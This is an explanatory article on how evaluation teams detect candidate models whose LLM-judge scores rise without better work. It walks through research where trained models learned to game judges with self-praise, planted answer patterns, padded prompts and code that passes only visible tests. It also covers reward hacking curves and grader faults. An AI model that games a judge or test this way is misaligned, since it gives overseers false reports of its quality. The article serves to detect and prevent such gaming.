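# Detecting judge-gamed improvements in model evaluation pipelines

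## Judges, objective tests and the decision to promote a model

Teams that build on large language models often train a new version, pick a different checkpoint (a saved state of a model from some point in its training) or rewrite the prompt. Each time, someone has to decide whether the new version should replace the one in use. Many teams base that decision on an evaluation pipeline, which runs both versions on the same tasks and compares their scores. The scores often come from another language model, usually called the judge, which reads and grades each output. Judges make mistakes, so a new version can score higher because its work is better or because the judge errs in its favour more often, and the team can't tell which from the score alone.

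### From test items to a promotion decision

A pipeline starts with items, which are tasks with defined inputs and a criterion of success, such as a maths question, a bug report with the relevant code, or a customer's refund request. Two versions of the system work through the items. The incumbent is the version in use, and the candidate is the model, checkpoint or prompt that may replace it. Because a model can give different answers to the same question, careful teams run each item several times. Anthropic's January 2026 guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, calls each attempt a trial.

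The guide also distinguishes the record of what a system wrote and did from the resulting outcome. An agent, a model that uses tools over many steps, may finish by reporting that it has booked a flight. The outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. A grader that reads only the agent's report will pass it even if it made no reservation.

A judge or an objective measure then grades the output. A judge receives the output, usually with a written rubric, and returns a pass or fail, a number, or a choice between two outputs. An objective measure can still be wrong, but its result does not depend on a model's opinion. For example, a script compares the answer with a stored one, runs a program's tests, or queries the database for the reservation.

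The last step is promotion, the decision to replace the incumbent with the candidate. This decision can have more than two outcomes. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) describes a gate at which a team ships a change, drops it, or sends it to an A/B test, which randomly assigns live users to one version or the other. A/B tests measure what users do, but they take days or weeks, so Anthropic recommends automated evaluation as the first line of defence on every agent change and model upgrade.

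### Why use a judge at all

Human judgment has been the standard for grading language models, but *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is slow and expensive to collect at scale. At the upper end, an oncologist who labels outputs can cost $500 an hour, and some tasks take several hours (*Metric Match*, 2026). A model judge is cheaper, and a script is cheaper still and gives the same result every time. But a script fails when many different answers would be good. Checking against a stored string can't show whether a reply to an angry customer explained the refund clearly, or whether a research summary left out something important.

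On professional reasoning tasks, model judges can agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. In *PRBench* (2025), two experts and several models marked which rubric criteria each response met, over 101 tasks. Agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and reaches 1 when two graders always agree. GPT-4.1 scored 0.605 against the experts, and the experts scored 0.589 against each other. Judges did worse than humans in a 30-scenario sample from another benchmark, cited in *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026). The judge's agreement was 0.61, on a similar scale, while human graders agreed with one another at 0.74 to 0.82. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that judge accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%, depending on the judging method and the underlying model, and that this choice moved some agents by up to 13 places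 in the ranking. Good agreement on one kind of task is therefore weak evidence of good agreement on another. What matters for a promotion decision is which version the judge's remaining mistakes favour, and agreement scores are little help in determining that.

An objective measure gives evaluators a reference that does not depend on the judge. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* argues that a leaderboard without one offers no way to notice that the judge itself has drifted. However, a test checks only what its author wrote it to check. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, had four maintainers of open-source projects review 296 code changes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that takes real bug reports and grades each fix by running tests. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests, even after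 METR allowed for the maintainers' own inconsistency. They rejected some changes over style and project standards, and others because they broke something else or did not fix the bug. The figure indicates how much a passing test can miss, but it is not an upper limit on what agents can do, because the agents came from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to respond to review.

### How a judge's errors enter a comparison

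Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score for an output as a sum:

judge score = true quality + bias + noise

A judge's score is the sum of true quality, bias and noise. True quality is how well the output does the task. Bias is whatever the judge systematically adds or subtracts for features other than quality, such as length, flattery or self-praise. Noise is random scatter. Nobody observes true quality directly outside artificial set-ups, so we cannot tell from a higher score alone which part rose.

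A promotion decision concerns a difference between two such sums. Subtract the incumbent's average score from the candidate's and the result is:

difference in judge score = difference in true quality + difference in bias + noise

If the judge scores every output half a point too high, the error cancels when two versions are compared. But a judge that applies the same habit to every output can still favor one version if that version's outputs trigger the habit more often. Suppose the judge adds a full point whenever an answer ends with a confident statement that it is complete and correct. If the incumbent ends 20% of its answers that way and the candidate ends 80%, the candidate gains an average of 0.6 points over the incumbent without doing better work.

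If a judge has equal affinity for two models, the affinities also cancel when it picks the better of two outputs. In the statistical model from *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026), the chance that model A beats model B depends on the difference in their abilities, the order in which the judge reads their outputs, and the judge's affinity for A minus its affinity for B.

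Pass-or-fail verdicts need a slightly different tally, because the judge can pass an incorrect output or fail a correct one. The table shows how a hypothetical judge graded 200 outputs whose correctness is already known.

| | Output is right | Output is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 108 | 24 | 132 |
| Judge rejects | 12 | 56 | 68 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of right outputs that the judge accepts, here 108 of 120, or 90%. Specificity is the share of wrong outputs that it rejects, 56 of 80, or 70%. The judge false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts, 24 of 80, or 30%; it always equals one minus specificity. (It is not the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, which would be 24 of 132.)

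True accuracy in the table is 60%, but the judge's pass rate is 66%. In general:

pass rate = accuracy × sensitivity + (1 − accuracy) × judge false-positive rate

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge with these same error rates to show that the direction of the distortion depends on the model's true accuracy. The judge overestimates accuracy when the true figure is below 75%, because there are many wrong outputs to accept by mistake, and underestimates it when the true figure is above 75%, because mistaken rejections then outnumber mistaken acceptances.

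If this judge grades a candidate that is right 70% of the time, with the same two error rates, the pass rate is 72%, so a real gain of 10 points appears as a gain of 6. Schultzberg gives the general rule that when the error rates are the same for both models, the measured difference equals the true difference multiplied by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 0.6 here. As long as that factor is above zero, the judge shrinks the difference but keeps its direction.

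A second candidate is right 60% of the time, the same as the incumbent, but its wrong answers are more persuasive, and the judge accepts 45% of them instead of 30%. Its pass rate is also 72%, so the judge scores it the same as the first candidate, whose accuracy improved by 10 points.

Small differences in a judge's error rates between two versions can make an improvement look like a loss. In Schultzberg's example, the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and the new version is right 65% of the time, 2 points more than the old one. If the judge's error rates were the same for both versions, the measured gain would be 1.7 points. If the judge is just 3 points less sensitive to the new version's right answers, it wrongly rejects a further 1.95% of that version's outputs, and the measured change becomes a loss of 0.25 points. A larger test set would make this measurement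 more precise but would not correct the error.

This also happens with real models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam questions with known answers. Neither model had been tuned to the judges used in the paper. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but two judges scored it 12.7 and 11.5 points below Qwen because both were far worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers were Gemma's. Biology was the paper's severe case, but the errors did not cancel in mathematics, its better-behaved case, either. There the models were practically level in accuracy, and the judges scored Gemma about 4 points below Qwen.

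### What counts as a judge-gamed improvement

A judge-gamed improvement is a rise in judge score that comes from the judge's errors rather than better work. In the sum above, the bias has grown and the quality has not. Wang and colleagues define reward hacking during training in nearly the same way, as average bias rising while average true quality stays flat or falls. In real candidates, a little of the gain can be earned and the rest gamed. The label then applies only to the gamed part.

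A solution can be gamed without any person intending it or any model representing the judge, because selection by score is enough to favour outputs that the judge overrates. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) studies gaming in an ordinary loop with no jailbreaks or hidden instructions to the judge. One model writes eight solutions to a small Python task, an evaluator ranks them by averaging visible test results with a judge's score, and the best two seed the next batch. The cycle runs for twelve rounds. The paper counts a solution as gamed, whatever the reason, if it scores 0.8 or more with the evaluator and fails a separate set of tests that the loop never uses.

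A team can observe divergence, which is a rise in judge score, relative to the incumbent, that the objective measure does not match. Divergence is strong if the objective measure falls and weak if it stays flat. Gaming is one possible explanation for divergence, and there are three others.

Chance is one possible reason for a judge score to rise while accuracy falls. With 100 items, an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about 5 points, so an equally good candidate can easily look several points worse. With 1,000 items, the standard error is about 1.5 points. A statistical test can show how large a difference chance alone could plausibly produce. The team can also repeat the comparison on fresh items, where a judge gain or accuracy loss due to chance tends to disappear, while a gamed gain tends to persist because the judge keeps making the same mistakes.

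A judge and an objective test can also disagree because a candidate improves one quality at the expense of another. Anthropic's guide gives the example of a refund task in which a judge grades empathy and clarity while a database check confirms that the refund went through. A candidate that explains itself better but completes fewer refunds would raise the first score and lower the second, and both scores would be right. Schultzberg's analysis of headline experiments from the website Upworthy compared a judge's ratings of how clearly each headline told readers what they would get with the clicks it received. Over 183 headline changes, the effect on clarity accounted for about 2% of the variation in the effect on clicks. The judge could still have been right about clarity. Repairing the judge will not resolve a real trade-off, so the team has to decide which quality it wants more.

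The third explanation is a broken objective test. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce published research results. An Anthropic researcher then found, among other faults, that the grader marked "96.12" wrong because the reference answer was "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after fixes, but Anthropic also made the software around the model less restrictive, so grading errors explain only part of the increase. Tan and colleagues likewise found correct answers that an automatic checker had marked wrong because of their formatting. OpenAI warned in July 2026 that coding tests copied from real projects can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change and not every valid solution. A candidate that formats its answers differently, or solves a problem by an unexpected route, can therefore score lower on the objective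 test even though its work has improved, and the judge's higher score is then correct.

A hypothetical team evaluates its incumbent model and a candidate on 1,000 items. The judge accepts 700 of the incumbent's outputs and 780 of the candidate's, so the judge pass rate rises from 70% to 78%. By the objective measure, 620 of the incumbent's outputs and 580 of the candidate's are correct, so accuracy falls from 62% to 58%. If the team promotes on judge score alone, it will replace the incumbent. If it checks both measures, it will see a strong divergence, with the judge pass rate up 8 points and accuracy down 4, but it won't yet know why.

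## How judge scores rise without better work

If the hypothetical team's judge accepts 90% of right outputs from both versions, then by the team's figures it accepts about 37% of the incumbent's wrong outputs and about 61% of the candidate's. A judge can have different error rates on two models without anybody intending it, as Fiedler's biology comparison showed. But we would also expect a gap like this if somebody had used the judge's score to build or choose the candidate.

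Optimization pressure is the amount of training, selection or rewriting guided by a score. It can exploit a judge's errors in four ways. A team can train a model with the judge's score as the reward, or sample many answers to each question and return the one the judge scores highest (best-of-n). It can also rewrite the prompt and keep the edits that raise the score, or score many finished candidates and promote the top one. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, compares the first three as different ways of exploiting the same errors.

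Best-of-n is the easiest route to work through by hand. The judge from the earlier table accepts 90% of right outputs and 30% of wrong ones. On a hard question that the model gets right 5% of the time, a single answer passes the judge 33% of the time. If the model writes eight independent answers and the system returns one that the judge accepts, the pass rate rises 63 points to 96%. But only about 14% of the accepted answers are right, so accuracy rises 8 points, to about 13%.

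Accuracy can fall only if the judge ranks some wrong answers above right ones. Suppose 1 answer in 100 is wrong in a way that earns the judge's top score. With four samples per question, such an answer appears for about 4% of questions. Otherwise the judge chooses among ordinary answers, which it does fairly well, so selection improves accuracy overall. With 100 samples, such an answer appears for about 63% of questions and the judge picks it every time, so selection lowers accuracy.

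### The overoptimization curves

Researchers measured this rise and fall before general-purpose language models became the usual judges. The common automated grader in training was then a reward model, a language model fine-tuned to output one number that predicts which answers people prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied how real quality changes as a model is optimized harder against such a grader. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and called its scores the gold reward. They then trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimized a language model against one of these proxies, and tracked both the proxy's score and the gold reward.

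The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. The paper plots this against d, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the optimized model's outputs have moved from those of the starting model. Two formulas fitted the gold reward well:

best-of-n: gold reward = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α reflects how much early optimization helps, and β how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. Under the first formula, gold reward peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. The KL divergence of best-of-n is roughly log n − 1 for large n, so it grows slowly. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, then tested it with n up to 60,000 and found that it still fit.

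Bigger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons, allowed more real improvement before quality declined. A bigger language model gained less from optimization but did not overoptimize more. In the experimenters' set-up, penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point worked like stopping training early and gave no extra quality at a given distance, though they warned that this result might depend on the training settings. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same effect, so a team has no common unit for adding up the optimization pressure from different methods.

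Gao and colleagues also worked out why random error can't explain the fall. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, then whenever the proxy score goes up, the expected gold reward goes up by a fixed fraction of that amount:

fraction that is real = variance of gold reward ÷ (variance of gold reward + variance of noise)

That fraction is positive, so real quality lags behind the score but doesn't drop. Where quality did drop, most of the drop was attributed to errors that get worse as outputs move away from the proxy's training data. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better because, in its training data, they were. Optimization then produces answers far longer than any in that data, and the score still rises.

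The main limitation is that the gold reward also came from a model, so the experiment left out any mismatch between the ratings and what people want. Later work has found the same rise and fall in other settings. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Rafailov and colleagues that found it in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes it as a common trend in best-of-n sampling and notes that averaging several reward models reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the turning point the hacking threshold, beyond which more selection lowers the true reward while the proxy reward still rises.

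The curve doesn't always have this shape. Wahi lists others from the research on selection, including steady improvement and immediate decline. The shape depends on where the judge's errors lie relative to the outputs that optimization favours. So a team can't assume that the early part of training against a judge is safe.

### Training against a language-model judge

Haosen Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, ran experiments in which the early improvement barely appeared at all. Two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The reward came from an ordinary language model that read the problem and the proposed solution, without the correct answer, and judged whether the final answer was right. Wang tested 12 pairings of judge and model. Judge acceptance rose in all 11 where it was logged, but no pairing gained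 more than 4 points of average accuracy on held-out problems. These four show the range:

| Judge | Model in training | Judge acceptance, start to step 150 | Accuracy, start to step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 66% to 78% | 61% to 61% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 57% to 91% | 33% to 25% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 78% to 99% | 61% to 43% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 62% to 100% | 33% to 2% |

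The first row is a weak divergence and the others are strong ones. Better judges accepted fewer wrong answers, as did larger judges within the same model family. Across families, judges of similar size (7 or 8 billion parameters) differed widely in how many wrong answers they ended up accepting. The accepted mistakes could be ordinary ones. One solution was correct until its last line, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

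To check that the training recipe could work, Wang repeated it with the true answers as the reward. The 1.5B model then gained about 5 points of accuracy, so its earlier failure to improve was due to the judges. The 0.5B model showed no clear gain even with true answers, so its flat results can't be attributed to the judge in the same way. The main test used only 200 problems, so Wang could have missed small real gains.

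Accuracy on the answers sampled during training rose in 11 of the 12 pairings, in one case from 23% to 47%. Wang checked four of the rising runs at step 50 and found that most of the increase came from the model more consistently giving the answer that was already most likely. Accuracy when the model always gave its most likely answer had hardly changed. An objective measure can therefore falsely reassure a team that samples answers differently in the test and in the product.

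### A judge with a known bias

With a real judge it is hard to say which of its many habits a model has learned to exploit, or when. Wang and colleagues got around this by building a judge whose extra bias they controlled. Their environment, CHERRL, uses two graders. One scores each answer against a rubric in the normal way, and its score serves as the clean reference. The other only checks whether the answer has a chosen feature. If it does, the reward goes up by a fixed bonus:

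training reward = clean score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

The four features were certain words, blessing phrases (which the paper calls tone), praise of the answer itself, and a particular output format. The team trained Qwen3-4B on two datasets, VerInstruct for instruction following and HealthBench for medical questions. Combining each feature with each dataset gave eight settings, with one bias in each. Both graders were Qwen3.5-27B. The team dated the onset of hacking to the step by which the training reward had diverged from the clean score and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers. Because any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most frequent result.

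Hacking appeared in six of the eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. The exceptions were the tone bias on VerInstruct and the format bias on HealthBench. The paper suggests that the model may have produced those features so rarely on those tasks that it would have needed much longer to come across the bonus.

The timing of the hacking followed a pattern. In the first 60 steps, before any hacking, the researchers measured the odds ratio between an answer having the feature and being good. A ratio above 1 means answers with the feature were more likely to be good. The table lists this ratio with the onset of hacking and the later test results. The last column gives scores on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which a model judge compares answers in pairs.

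| Training data and added bias | Onset step | Odds ratio | Score on the trained skill | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, none | – | – | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| VerInstruct, words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 | 9.5 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 | 7.0 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 | 10.5 |
| HealthBench, none | – | – | 47.4 | 10.6 |
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 | 10.7 |
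| HealthBench, words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 | 10.5 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 | 8.5 |

Within each dataset, the lower the odds ratio, the later the hacking began. A feature that tends to come with good answers gets reinforced along with them, so the model soon produces it often enough to receive the bonus. Self-praise mostly accompanied worse answers, and hacking with it took over 450 steps to begin. Once hacking had started, use of the feature usually rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The format bias spread more slowly, probably because the format was hard for the model to produce. When asked for it directly, Qwen3-4B produced it only 66% of the time, compared with 95% or more for the other features.

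For VerInstruct, IFBench measures the trained skill by testing whether a model follows instructions that can be checked. Clean training raised the score from 31.7 to 33.3, while training with the self-praise bias lowered it to 23.7. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8, compared with 47.4 after clean training and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bias. In both cases, training with the bias was worse than no training. The late-starting bias also did the most damage, so a run that looks healthy for its first few hundred steps may still go badly wrong.

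Arena-Hard scores barely reflected some of these losses. The VerInstruct model that had learned to praise itself was nearly 10 points worse at following instructions than the cleanly trained one, yet it scored 2 points higher on Arena-Hard. In the HealthBench case, Arena-Hard scores did reflect the loss from self-praise, at 8.5 against 10.6. Some mismatch is expected because Arena-Hard tests different skills, but the researchers suspect that its judge rewarded the same habits as the biased one. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) also reports that errors a model learns to exploit in one judge can carry over to judges from other model families.

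CHERRL makes hacking easier to see than it would be in practice. Its bonus of 0.5 is large, because the paper counts an answer as successful when its clean score exceeds 0.5, although varying the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 did not change the order in which the biases were found. The clean score also comes from a model that has its own biases. Real judges have many overlapping biases that nobody has listed in advance.

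### Which flaw gets exploited first

Testing a judge on flawed answers shows which ones it would accept. It doesn't show which ones a model will learn to produce. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose a score that combines the two, called exposure:

exposure = how often the starting model produces the pattern × how often the judge wrongly accepts it

The second factor is the judge's false-positive rate for that pattern. Multiplying exposure by the number of answers in a training step gives the expected number of rewards for the pattern per step. In a step with 256 answers, a pattern that appears in 3% of them and that the judge wrongly rewards 60% of the time earns about 4.6 rewards. A pattern that the judge wrongly rewards 90% of the time but that appears in only 0.5% of the answers earns about 1.2. The first pattern should spread sooner, even though the judge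 misses the second more often when it appears.

The experiments used a 1.5-billion-parameter model, maths problems with whole-number answers, and seven judges that compared each answer with a reference. The researchers picked 14 known kinds of answer that contain no real work but that some judges accept. The model almost never produced these by itself (19 of 174,760 responses), so the researchers planted them in a short round of fine-tuning before the main training. They rotated the rates across runs so that each kind was common in some and rare in others. They recorded every exposure score before training began.

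Of the 36 main runs, 12 led to exploitation. In all 12, the pattern exploited first had the highest exposure. It had the highest judge false-positive rate in only 6, and it was the pattern the model had produced most often in only 2. Exposure had a smaller advantage over the false-positive rate in the easier task of predicting whether a pattern would be exploited at all. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, exposure scored 0.974 and the false-positive rate alone scored 0.937.

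A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether it would be exploited. One judge graded 97.9% of ordinary answers correctly, and the model it was derived from graded 93.3% correctly. On hard problems, the more accurate judge was exploited in all three of its runs and the less accurate one in one run, because the more accurate judge was much more likely to accept the planted patterns. A team deciding whether to promote a candidate model may measure a low judge error rate on the incumbent's outputs because the incumbent rarely makes the mistakes that fool the judge, but the candidate may make them often.

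Exploitation happened only on hard problems, which the starting model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. The explanation lies in the training method, GRPO, which Haosen Wang and the CHERRL team also used. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same problem, here eight, and compares each reward with the group's average. If q is the share of the group that the judge accepts, then each accepted answer gets a push, called its advantage, of

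√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

Early in training, the judges accepted about 61% to 67% of answers on easy problems and about 19% to 23% on hard ones. A fake answer that got through on an easy problem was one success among many, so its advantage was only 0.7 to 0.8, compared with 1.7 to 2.0 on a hard problem. Each successful fake therefore counted about 2.6 times as much on hard problems. The hard and easy problems came from somewhat different sources, but the gap in advantage remained when Lyu and colleagues looked at problems from a single source.

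Blocking one flaw didn't solve the problem for long. In four further runs, the researchers made the training process reject one pattern outright, and in three, exposure correctly predicted which pattern the model would exploit instead. When they blocked the pattern the model had originally exploited, exploitation began just 10 or 20 steps later. Exposure is also little help in predicting what happens after the model starts exploiting the first flaw. In several runs, the model later switched to a second pattern that the judge accepted even more readily.

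All this evidence comes from one small model and from flaws that the researchers knew about and planted. In the runs without planting, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps. The result also held in six runs with only two planted patterns, at 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data, where exposure identified the winning pattern each time. But a larger model might find unknown flaws, and an exposure score can't be calculated for those.

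### Rewriting prompts and choosing among candidates

Optimizing prompts can also raise judge scores without improving the work, even when no model is trained. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running automatic prompt optimizers on contract review, legal compliance and code quality. In each loop, a language model rewrote a prompt, the system ran it on test cases, and the loop kept the versions that scored well. One judge checked whether the system's explanation of a problem matched a human reviewer's. The optimizer changed the prompt so that every explanation opened with a stock passage full of terms this judge rewarded. The judge's pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no more precise at finding actual problems. These figures come from single runs on small test suites, so the exact size of the increase means little, but re-running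 an unchanged suite typically changed the result by no more than one case.

In an extreme case from October 2024, Zheng, Pang and colleagues gave the same irrelevant response to every question on AlpacaEval 2.0, a widely used chat benchmark with a model judge, and reached an 86.5% length-controlled win rate (*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*).

Unlike model weights, prompts can be read, so a reviewer could have spotted the stock passage. But Wahi cautions that reading a prompt doesn't tell you how the model will behave with it, since a one-line change can alter behavior far more than a long addition. An accepted prompt also applies to every later input, so a trick that would have spoiled one answer in a best-of-n search spoils all of them.

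The fourth route is picking the highest-scoring candidate, which can raise scores even without optimization. Suppose a team has twenty checkpoints or prompts, none of them tuned to the judge. They will still differ in how often they happen to trigger its biases, so the one with the highest score is likely to be one that the judge overrates. The fraction from Gao and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much of its lead is real. If the candidates' true accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the judge's bias towards them varies independently with a standard deviation of 2 points, the real share of any lead is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or a fifth. A candidate that scores 5 points above the average is then probably about 1 point better than average.

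That assumes bias and quality are unrelated. If the candidates that appeal most to the judge tend to do worse work, a higher score can indicate lower accuracy. With these numbers, that happens when the correlation between bias and quality is below −0.5. Random error in the scores makes the problem worse as the list of candidates grows.

A measured improvement can also come from a fault in the software around the judge. In an early version of Wahi's system, an optimizer rewrote the instructions of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5, and the system selected the versions whose ratings came closest to reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned text that the software couldn't read, and the software recorded a 3 for everything without reporting an error. The reference ratings clustered nearer to 3 than the original judge's 4s and 5s did,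 so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The system promoted the empty rubric, and only a human check caught the mistake.

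## Choosing objective measures to set beside the judge

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that a team can't tell whether its judge's verdicts are correct from the records it already has, such as the verdicts, rewards and sampled answers. Suppose a judge has accepted 780 of 1,000 outputs. All 780 might be right, or 200 of them might be wrong. The verdicts are the same in both cases, so a model trained on them develops in the same way and leaves the same records. Any alarm computed from those records would go off equally often in both cases. Somebody has to add information about correctness from outside the judge, even if only by reading some outputs and spotting the mistakes.

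An objective measure can expose gaming only if its errors are unrelated to the judge's, it was not used to train or select the candidate, and it tests the same skill as the judge on the same items.

When choosing a second check, it can matter more that its errors are unrelated to the judge's than that they are few. In the running example, if the judge accepts 90% of right outputs from both the incumbent and the candidate, it also accepts 142 of the incumbent's 380 wrong outputs and 258 of the candidate's 420. A second check that accepts every right output, and half of the wrong ones the judge accepts, would pass 691 of the incumbent's outputs and 709 of the candidate's. A 4-point fall in accuracy would then look like a gain of almost 2 points. A check that also made 200 mistakes, but at random among the wrong outputs, would pass about 715 and 685, which still shows a fall of 3 points.

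A check also loses its value once somebody optimizes against it. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to verify robot behaviour, recommends scoring outputs twice, once with the verifier used in training and once with verifiers not used in training. It also warns that optimization can invalidate a verifier's calibration, because the trained system's outputs differ from those used to calibrate the verifier.

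If the judge grades customer emails and the objective measure covers maths questions, a disagreement may only mean that the candidate got better at one and worse at the other. Using the same items for both removes this explanation. It also lets the team read the outputs that passed the judge but failed the objective check.

### What each kind of check can miss

Exact match compares a final answer with a stored one. Persuasive writing can't change the score, but exact match works only for tasks with one short answer and doesn't measure anything else in the output. It counts lucky guesses and leaked answers as successes, and it can mark correct answers wrong because of their formatting.

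The main weakness of program tests is that they can miss errors on inputs they leave out. One of the coding tasks in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, by Idil Gozel, was to merge number intervals that overlap or touch. The search settled on a program that also merged (1, 2) with (3, 4), which don't touch. It passed every test in the selection loop because none of them included such a pair. The judge found the faulty line, described what it did and gave it as a reason for full marks. Held-out tests with random inputs caught the fault on the first input.

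Passing the visible tests but failing the held-out ones is a useful sign of gaming. However, *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for this behaviour, found three gamed solutions that passed both sets because the test cases were poorly distributed. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) describes ways to make such tests harder to game. Its grader rebuilds each program from source, so a tampered copy left by the agent has no effect. For optimization tasks, it generates inputs at grading time. It also alters public tests whose expected outputs an agent could have memorized.

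The tests also need to be checked. Gozel wrote sixteen deliberately broken programs, and the held-out tests caught fifteen. Tracing each test to the task description also revealed two that required behavior the description didn't specify. The number of tests is a poor guide to their strength, so Gozel counts a held-out test only if some known wrong program passes all the visible tests and fails it. Twelve of the thirteen held-out tests met this criterion.

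For longer answers, a team can compare the output with a reference answer. A rule that counts shared words will mark down a good answer that uses different wording. A language model handles paraphrase better, but using one makes the check another judge. Lyu and colleagues' judges all had the reference answer, and some still accepted answers that contained no work.

Constraint checks test whether an output meets requirements such as a word limit, a valid file format or a compulsory section. They are reliable and take little compute, but an output can pass all of them and still be useless.

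Blind human labels come from people who don't know which version produced an output. People can assess qualities that no script can, but they may share the judge's preference for confident prose. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* cites earlier research in which both people and models trained on their preferences favoured convincing answers over correct ones. Labellers therefore need the time and sources to check an answer, and shouldn't just be asked which one reads better.

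Later user outcomes, such as whether a customer had to write in again or a developer reverted a change, are closest to what the team cares about. But they come slowly, and many things besides quality affect them. User ratings are weaker evidence than these outcomes, because a customer may give a thumbs-up to a wrong answer before discovering the error.

### When only part of the work can be checked

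Much of the work teams give to judges is open-ended, but parts of it have right answers. A script can count words, look up whether a cited document exists and check that a quotation appears in it, but a reader has to decide whether the quotation supports the claim. Gozel required every quantitative claim in a set of published evaluation criteria to point to an exact quotation from its source. Five of the fifteen claims in the first draft failed. The source contradicted one, and the other four overstated the evidence.

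The properties most worth checking are the ones the judge's instructions reward least. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with a language model grading each answer against a rubric written for that question. In the medical run with a strong grader, three frontier models compared the trained model with the original. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not. On a 7-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

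The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was on whether an answer contained something, and less than 9% was on whether its claims were true or whether it avoided something unwanted. During training, the answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. The evidence is correlational, and these quality ratings came from models. But a team could track length and accuracy without a judge by measuring length with a script and having people check a random sample of claims against a textbook.

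Partial checks are better at revealing losses than confirming gains. If the judge score rises by 8 points and the share of correct claims stays flat, the candidate may have become clearer or better organized, which a fact check doesn't measure. But if the share falls, the candidate has got worse in at least one respect, whatever its judge score.

### The hidden-anchor audit

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* uses exact match to measure how far a judge's verdicts can drift from the truth. Chenyu Zhou had Qwen3-4B write four answers to each of a set of GSM8K maths problems and then judge them without seeing the correct answers. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected ones, trained the model to prefer the accepted ones, and ran this self-play loop twice. The hidden anchor was an exact match between the model's final answer and the dataset's solution. This anchor never appeared in a prompt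 or influenced training. Zhou also switched off the model's extended reasoning, which kept its accuracy low and left plenty of wrong answers for the judge to accept.

Averaged over three runs on 1,319 test problems, the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed at about 20%. The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were shorter on average than before and neatly set out, but contained arithmetic mistakes. When Zhou rewarded exact matches instead of the judge's approval, the gap between pass rate and accuracy stayed the same and accuracy rose by about 3 points. The inflation therefore came from the judge's reward, not the training method.

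The formula for the pass rate given earlier shows how large the gap can get. Subtracting accuracy from both sides gives:

pass rate − accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × judge false-positive rate − accuracy × (1 − sensitivity)

The last term is the share of outputs that are right but rejected, so it can't be negative, and leaving it out can only make the right-hand side larger. The judge false-positive rate can't exceed 1. Therefore:

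pass rate − accuracy ≤ 1 − accuracy

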